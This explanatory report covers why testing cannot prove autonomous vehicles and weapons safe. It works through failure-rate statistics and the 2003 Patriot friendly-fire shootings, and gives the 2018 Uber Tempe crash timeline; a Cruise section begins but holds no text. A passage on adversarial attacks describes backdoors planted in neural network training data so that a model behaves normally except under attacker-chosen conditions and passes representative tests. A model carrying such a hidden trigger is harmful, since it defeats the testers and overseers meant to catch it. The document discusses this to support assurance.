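# Testing and assuring the safety and cybersecurity of autonomous weapons and vehicles

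## Why testing alone cannot show that an autonomous system is safe

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out physical actions without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, missile batteries that select and engage incoming targets, and uncrewed aircraft that plan their own manoeuvres. Before such a machine goes onto a public road or into a combat unit, its developers, and usually a regulator or military command, have to judge whether it is safe enough. Running the machine to see what goes wrong is essential and reveals many faults, but it cannot show by itself that the machine is safe enough. The machine may meet far more situations than anyone can test, and the worst failures are too rare for any affordable test to measure how often they happen. An attacker can also search for weaknesses that the testers missed.

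Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, attributes the difficulty to these machines' ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or foresaw. This ability makes them worth having, but it also makes their behaviour harder to predict.

### Terms and a small example

Engineers start by defining the conditions in which the system will operate, such as places, speeds, weather, traffic and, for a weapon, threats. These conditions make up its operating domain, which the car industry calls the "operational design domain". A taxi company might limit its cars to certain streets of one city, speeds below 45 miles per hour and days without snow. The engineers then look for hazards within that domain, meaning states of the system that can lead to harm. A car going too fast to stop for a person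 ahead is in a hazardous state even if the person gets out of the way.

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification is right for the system's real use. Suppose a specification requires a car to stop within 20 metres. A car that does so passes verification, but the specification fails validation if people in the city where the car is used often step into the road 10 metres ahead of traffic.

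The results of such checks go into an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is safety. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, divide a case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that link the two. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, point out that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test by measurement. Engineers therefore split it into smaller claims until each one can be checked directly against evidence.

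A very narrow claim, invented as an example, is that on dry streets in daylight, a car travelling at up to 25 miles per hour stops before it hits an adult who steps off the kerb at least 20 metres ahead. The reasoning is that the car will stop in time if its sensors detect the person within half a second and its brakes then halt it in the distance that remains. The evidence is 600 track trials with a dummy, in which detection never took longer than half a second, and brake measurements that give a braking distance of 9 metres. At 25 miles per hour, the car covers about 5.6 metres in half a second, so it needs less than 15 metres in all.

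A sceptical reader of this case would ask what the dummy was wearing, and whether it stepped out from behind a parked van in any of the trials. Each question raises a possible defeater, which is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. The engineers can respond by running more trials or narrowing the claim. Full cases contain hundreds of linked claims, and there are published methods for building them step by step. Dstl advises people writing these cases to look for unfavourable evidence too, and warns that a team that finds none has probably not looked hard enough.

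### More scenes than anyone can try

The example covers one kind of event in good weather. To cover city driving in general, a tester might describe each street scene by twelve factors, including the time of day, the amount of rain, the speed of the car ahead, and the position and clothing of the nearest pedestrian. If each factor can take ten values, there are 10^12 combinations. At a million simulations a day, testing them all would take about 2,700 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in under three years, but adding three more such factors would bring the time back to 2,700 years. The twelve factors also describe only a single moment, while a real drive is a long sequence of moments in which other people react to what the car has just done.

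Many engineered objects don't need to be tested under every condition. If a bridge holds 40 tonnes, it will hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this reasoning fails for software. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and there is usually no single stress, like weight on a bridge, that a tester can increase until the software fails. A car that copes with light rain and with heavy rain may still fail in moderate rain at dusk. Testers can therefore only sample the possible conditions. Dstl adds that evenly spaced samples may still cover the problem badly, because they need to include the conditions that matter in use, such as a fair share of images from each kind of weather.

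Machine learning also takes away the written specification that testers normally rely on. Most autonomous vehicles recognise objects with a neural network, a program whose developers set its internal numbers by training it on a large number of labelled images. The requirement to recognise pedestrians is defined only by the pictures of pedestrians the developers supply. That definition is imprecise, and it may leave out a person in a wheelchair, a child in a costume or a man carrying a mattress. Verification compares a product with its specification, and this component has no specification beyond those examples. The tests are also hard to mark automatically, because no written rule gives the correct answer for a new image and a person has to label it.

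Some researchers have tried to replace sampling with mathematical proof. One property they have tried to prove is pointwise robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given image stays the same under every small change within a chosen limit. Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2019 and had little confidence in them as evidence about real vehicles. The choice of limit was arbitrary. Each proof also covered only one image and small changes to it, and nobody can list in advance all the images a car's cameras will take.

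### How many miles without a death

Road testing does not require a list of scenarios, because traffic produces them in roughly their natural proportions. The tester can simply count failures, but must decide how much driving is enough.

Let r be the chance of a failure in any one mile, the same for every mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)^n, which for a small r is very nearly e^(−rn). A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below r needs a distance so long that a car with rate r would have had only a 1 − C chance of completing it cleanly. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

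n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 per cent confidence the numerator is very close to 3, so the number of miles the tester needs is about 3 divided by the rate. The same rule works for trials, so the 600 clean trials with the dummy show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that detection is late less than once in 200 attempts.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, applied this calculation to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars do no worse than human drivers, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

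That figure is a lower bound, since it assumes a perfect record and would show very little. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their failure rate to within 20 per cent, and to show that they are 20 per cent better than human drivers. They did the same for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

| What the tester wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
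|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one* | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

*With an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

The 8.8 billion miles is how far cars would have to drive, at the human death rate, to produce about 96 deaths. A tester needs that many, (1.96/0.2)², to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. Safer cars are harder to measure because they produce fewer deaths to count. Small improvements are harder still to confirm. Showing from deaths that the cars are 20 per cent safer than people would take 11 billion miles, and showing that they are 5 per cent safer would take 215 billion.

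The human fatality rate used as the benchmark also changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, put it at 1.10 for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. With these rates, the formula gives 272 million and 294 million miles, respectively.

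When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By September 2026 its successor, the taxi company Waymo, had covered 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). That is long enough to be informative about injuries, since it is well above the 161 million miles in the table, but it is only about a fortieth of the 11 billion miles for deaths. The injury comparison also needs care because the table uses national rates for all roads and vehicles, while a taxi fleet keeps to its own operating domain and should be compared with people driving on the same streets.

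The required distance also depends on how many deaths occur during testing. At the 2013 fatality rate, it is 275 million miles if there are none. Kalra and Paddock also give a more general formula that allows for k failures, and with one death the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

A software update reduces the value of the accumulated test miles even more, because they are evidence about the version that drove them and the new version is a different program. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, so a tester who wants high confidence in the repaired software has to run it for a long time again without seeing a failure. On the strictest reading, none of the earlier miles count towards the new version. If a company with Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars released new software every month, it would gather less than 2 million miles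 on each version, under one per cent of what it needs.

Few engineers would discard all the earlier miles after a small change, and the strict reading also ignores everything else they know about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by one of the researchers who later reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, objects that nobody builds a vehicle without many precautions. It argues that the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The same group has since extended its method to changes in the car or in its use. This better describes what developers do, but road testing alone still cannot show that the car is safe. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence, which has to come from something other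 than miles driven.

### Earlier results from aircraft software

Specialists in aircraft software had reached the same limit more than twenty years before. In civil aviation, the most critical equipment must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of operation. Large fleets need a limit this strict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

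In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated what it would take to confirm by testing that a system has a failure probability of no more than 10^-9 on a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10^10 hours between failures, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

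They called a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in 10^7 hours. Human driving falls just short of that, since 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at 25 miles per hour, is roughly 2.7 deaths in 10^7 hours. A large taxi fleet can therefore meet the least demanding requirement in Kalra and Paddock's table, but a manufacturer of flight controls cannot do the equivalent before its aircraft enter service.

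Fixing each fault as testers find it and projecting the improvement forward still takes too long, because each remaining fault shows up more rarely than the one before. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 to under 0.001 after the programmers removed six faults. A curve through those points suggested that the program would meet the aviation target once they had removed 23, but the wait for the 23rd fault alone came to 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in real use that show the same pattern, with about a third of the faults each causing an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

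Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises an initial belief as evidence comes in, to work out how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. If the observer starts with no opinion and the system runs for a time t without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time s without failure is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and an observer who wants even odds of 10^9 more hours must first see 10^9 hours without failure.

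An observer who already strongly believes that a system is reliable needs less testing, but the resulting confidence then rests mainly on that prior belief. "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993) gives the example of an observer who has time for 1,000 hours of testing and wants a median life of 10^6 hours. That observer has to believe in the 10^6 figure more or less from the start. The paper then considers where such a belief might come from. A good track record helps only modestly. After ten successes in ten similar projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of an eleventh at 11/12. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but the paper judged that in 1993 this still fell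 short of the most demanding requirements.

Faster computers have since let testers run huge numbers of simulated hours. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous scenes more often than they really occur and correcting the estimate afterwards. Two decades after their original work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, held that its basic message still stood. They wrote that with very long simulated tests, the main doubts shift to whether the simulation equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a fail does so correctly. They also said that, contrary to a common reading of their work, the limit on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate is not a fixed number but depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it. They wanted designers to think about that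 evidence while the design can still change.

### When someone chooses the input

All the calculations so far assume that the test cases are statistically representative of what the system will meet in operation, a condition that Littlewood and Strigini state. An attacker deliberately creates situations that violate this condition.

A failure rate is a weighted average over all inputs x, the sum of p(x) × f(x), where p(x) is the probability that ordinary use produces x, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Testing estimates this sum. An input with a tiny p(x) adds almost nothing to it, which is reasonable when inputs arise by chance. But an attacker who knows a single input on which the system fails, and can arrange for the system to receive it, can cause the failure as often as they like, however small p(x) is.

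Suppose the car fails on exactly one of the 10^12 combinations in the earlier street-scene example. If every combination is equally likely, a tester who draws a million at random each day will need about 2,700 years, on average, to find it. That fault hardly matters for safety in ordinary traffic. But someone who has found it, perhaps by studying a stolen copy of the software, can set up the scene immediately. Every car with the same software has the same fault, so the scene will make any car in the fleet fail, and the failures will no longer be isolated accidents spread over years.

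Bloomfield and colleagues observe that covering a stop sign can have the same effect as an elaborately calculated change to an image. Dstl describes a subtler attack called a backdoor, in which an attacker alters a small part of a neural network's training data so that the network behaves normally except in circumstances the attacker has chosen. The network could pass any number of representative tests because those circumstances never arise in them.

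Safety and security claims need different evidence, even when they concern the same collision. An accident rate can partly support a claim about safety in ordinary use, but a security claim has to rest on what an attacker would need to succeed, such as access to the vehicle or its network, knowledge of the software, equipment and time. A hundred million miles without an attack may mean only that nobody has tried yet. Testers can employ a red team to play the attacker, and record what it tried, what access it had and how long it worked. They can also examine the program's code without running it. When Bloomfield and colleagues did this with YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in images, they found missing checks that could let the software load wrong but plausible numbers into its neural network. Neither method yields a failure rate, and the results of both go out of date as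 attackers learn new techniques.

One assurance case has to cover both safety and security because, as Bloomfield and colleagues write, a system that is not secure is not safe. They judged that a developer who relies on road experience alone is unlikely to succeed, especially once attacks are considered. Ordinary use and attack are even harder to separate for weapons, since an enemy who tries to deceive the system is part of its operating domain. Safety and security can also conflict in weapons. Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Protection from the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, while protection from the system's own faults favours simple, conservative designs.

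## The Patriot missile system's friendly-fire shootings in 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based weapon for shooting down aircraft and missiles. The US Army fielded it in January 1984, so by 2003 engineers had been testing and upgrading it for nearly twenty years. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot units still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the pilot's aircraft. The British and American inquiries that followed let readers compare what testers and trainers had assumed about a highly automated weapon with what happened in combat.

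### From radar track to missile

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, a van where a crew of two work at consoles. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the battery's computer follows it as a "track", a running record of its position and movement, and classifies the object. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first shooting, the computer identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. A symbol on the crew's screen then shows the classification, and the crew apply their rules of engagement.

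In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement once it is under way. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

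For that reason, the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. After the war, the Army was confident in the automatic mode and kept using it.

### Three incidents in eleven days

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, its flight profile met the criteria that a nearby Patriot battery's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions and so threaten the battery. The crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules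 allowed. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Hawley (2007) says they had less than ten seconds, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on the people who operate the system. The British board's figure may be more accurate because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, but even a minute is little time to question a warning of an incoming missile.

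The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the aircraft but may have thought the radar was Iraqi.

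On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

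In Hawley's account, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. A battery in automatic mode would then not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". When the missile track appeared, the officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

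The two accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command said that operators mistook the jet for a missile, but did not explain how. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. In Hawley's account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker as it approached and found the F/A-18 instead. The accounts also seem to differ on what the battery was ordered to do. The Post reports that the command centre ordered a launch, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as saying that the battery was ordered "to launch status" and that this step broke proper procedures. That wording fits Hawley's version better.

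### Assumptions that failed in the field

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles in Iraq. Nine missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, and its units engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Over the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Patriot's designers had built its largely automatic operating mode for heavy missile attacks, in which most tracks would be hostile.

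Even a small error rate matters when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. If the software misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. A crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time. American Patriot units actually made 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

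Testers would struggle to detect an error rate this low on a test range. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. By the rule of three from the previous section, they would need about 61,500 friendly flights without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was lower than that. Coalition aircraft made fewer flights in the whole campaign. The calculation is rough because some sorties never came near a battery and others passed several.

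The inquiries also found more specific failures, and testing had already exposed some of them.

The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. They were based on the assumption that an object with a matching flight profile and no IFF reply would be a missile. In Kuwait, a jet coming in to land also fitted that description, though the assumption is reasonable on a test range, where the objects that behave like missiles are missiles. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Hawley found that the software had also misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. The developers assumed that crews would catch these errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

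The second assumption was that a friendly aircraft would answer an IFF query. The Tornado passed a check on the ground before its engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted backup code, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted version of IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had built enough support for a lasting fix.

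Planners also assumed that batteries would share a common picture of the sky. The Ministry of Defence described the battery that shot down the Tornado as operating "autonomously", meaning without a direct link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages by radio through another battery. The British board considered that a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Defense Science Board found that the problem was general, because the links between Patriot and other radars, and the means of matching their tracks, did not exist in the form people had assumed.

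The Army considered crews ready for combat if they performed the standard drills well, and by this standard the crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained. But they had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms or the particular threats they would face in Iraq, and had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley quotes the Army's inquiry, which concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

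### Whether the crews were a safeguard

Someone was supervising the weapon in both shootings. By the British account, the crew decided to fire at the Tornado, and an officer ordered the missiles fired at the F/A-18. A human supervisor is therefore a safeguard only if they have reason to doubt the computer and enough time and knowledge to act on that doubt.

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry files, interviewing specialists and watching crews train and operate. They concluded that crews had trusted the automation without question, as the Army had taught them to.

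*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a contradiction in the supervisor's job. Designers automate a task because they think a machine does it better than a person, and then expect a person to notice when the machine is wrong. People are poor at watching a screen for hours when nothing unusual happens, a problem that also affects safety drivers in test cars. Those who rarely work the controls themselves are also slower to understand an unusual situation. Hawley and his colleagues use the term "positive human control" only when a decision to fire comes from conscious thought, rather than from accepting whatever the computer recommends. American air-defence units have long had to keep such control, under a requirement similar to the current US rules on autonomous weapons. In Hawley's experience, nobody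 has clearly defined the requirement, and in practice "a warm body at the system's control station" has been enough to meet it.

His team saw the problem recur in a 2006 trial. The Army was testing new software, written partly to correct the faults found in Iraq, with a unit that had trained on it for months. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and the testers often rewrote scenarios to work around the crews' weaknesses. Results from scenarios rewritten in this way do not show whether the software or the crew caused a failure, or how either would cope with something unexpected.

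This evidence is limited, partly because Hawley's work is a case study that does not compare well-trained crews with poorly trained ones. He also had an earlier position to defend, having warned of these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. The inquiries examined shootings that had happened, so they do not show how often a person prevented one. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes a journalist named Riggs, who was in a Patriot command post when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" But that employee was a technical specialist, which fits Hawley's view that supervision depends on expertise. The British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training of crews to trust the system.

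### Automation or organisation

In SpaceNews's summary, the Defense Science Board found that Patriot had too much autonomy. The board itself called the system's operating philosophy, displays and software a poor match for conditions in Iraq, and wanted operators to have more control. US Central Command instead attributed the loss of the Tornado to its transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors for the same loss, including the route planners' failure to allow for the position of Patriot batteries.

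Hawley puts most of the responsibility on the organisation. His Armed Forces Journal article *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes two problems, "undisciplined automation" and "automation misuse". In the first, designers automate everything they can and leave the operators whatever remains. Misuse occurs when crews rely too much on the automation. He traces both to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. He also thought it unfair that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order in the F/A-18 case. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

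Semi-automatic mode would probably have saved the F/A-18, because the officer's order to get ready would not have launched a missile. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down themselves decided to fire because of a wrong symbol and a missing reply. The organisational explanation covers both shootings, since the Army had chosen the mode, set the training standard and left crews to deal with known classification errors. This does not mean the Army should have removed the automation. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators.

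### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No unit fired again during the campaign. This prevented further mistakes but also, as Hawley points out, largely took Patriot out of action, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017.

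The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations. Engineers added a control to Patriot called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, which commanders had tried, but without the risk that an order to get ready will fire a missile.

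Training changed less, although crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team also ran a successful trial of a course built around repeated practice with expert feedback. Units could then buy the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. By 2017, training was not much longer, and crew members still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Operational tests of new software were still producing incidents like those in Iraq, particularly when events departed from the script.

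Friendly fire remains a danger for air defences generally. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile, and in March 2026 friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait. All the crews survived. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that week that accounts conflicted over whether a Kuwaiti Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the F-15s.

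## Two road crashes that the developers had not planned for: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

When Uber tested self-driving cars in Arizona, it relied on a person to catch the computer's mistakes, as the Army had relied on Patriot crews. In March 2018, one of those cars killed a woman who was crossing the road. Five years later in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just struck. The taxi stopped on top of her, then drove on and dragged her along the street. Investigators found no broken part in either company's car.

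For each crash, it helps to ask whether the company had identified the hazard, whether a test could have revealed it, and whether the company's test programme would have run that test. A company can fail on one of these and still do well on the other two.

### Uber in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's sensors and driving software was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route in Tempe. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting.

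The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The first detection came from radar, and the later classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path, or action |
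|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
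| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after most changes the software treated the woman as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software used the assumed goal and predicted that she would move along the left-hand lane, parallel to the car.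 At a normal walking pace of about 3 miles per hour, she was moving more than four feet a second towards the car's lane, so two positions a second apart would have shown where she was going.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Uber's developers had not programmed it to assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

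### Why the car did not brake

The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, and by then its plan to steer around the woman no longer worked. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, but did not brake hard just to lessen the impact.

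The braking limits mattered as well as the delay. Going by the speeds in the table, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If braking builds up at a steady rate j, the speed lost after t seconds is ½jt². With j at the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, a car that started braking immediately would have lost less than 4 metres per second before reaching her, and hit her at about 35 miles per hour instead of 39. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed. The same rough calculation then gives an impact at about 23 miles per hour.

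The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the rest. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, got a similar result on a test track, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

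### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk management and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

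Hawley had described the same weakness in Patriot crews, and the NTSB says it gets worse as automation becomes more reliable. Uber had reasons to expect this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, mostly after someone reported a possible violation. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car so that it could run more cars.

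Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations handled safety, and so was responsible both for running the test cars and for judging whether it was safe to run them. The division also had no safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding risks, deciding how to handle them and tracking them. It began building one after the crash and expected the work to take four or five years.

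Uber's instructors used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered such people on the road. Yet the software's design did not account for them. A safety manager who compared the training course with the software's known limits would probably have noticed the gap.

A test could have revealed the fault, since Thatcham's track set-up would also have worked with Uber's software in control. Uber later rebuilt the scene in simulation, where a September 2018 version of its software classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

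Uber's programme probably would not have run such a test before the crash. The NTSB describes the use of dummies to train operators, but no trials of the software against them. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if every run was a full lap, that makes 560,000 miles, about a five-hundredth of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Road testing also tends to hide this kind of fault, because when an operator brakes for a pedestrian, nobody sees what the software would have done unless an engineer works it out from the recorded data.

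### Cruise in San Francisco

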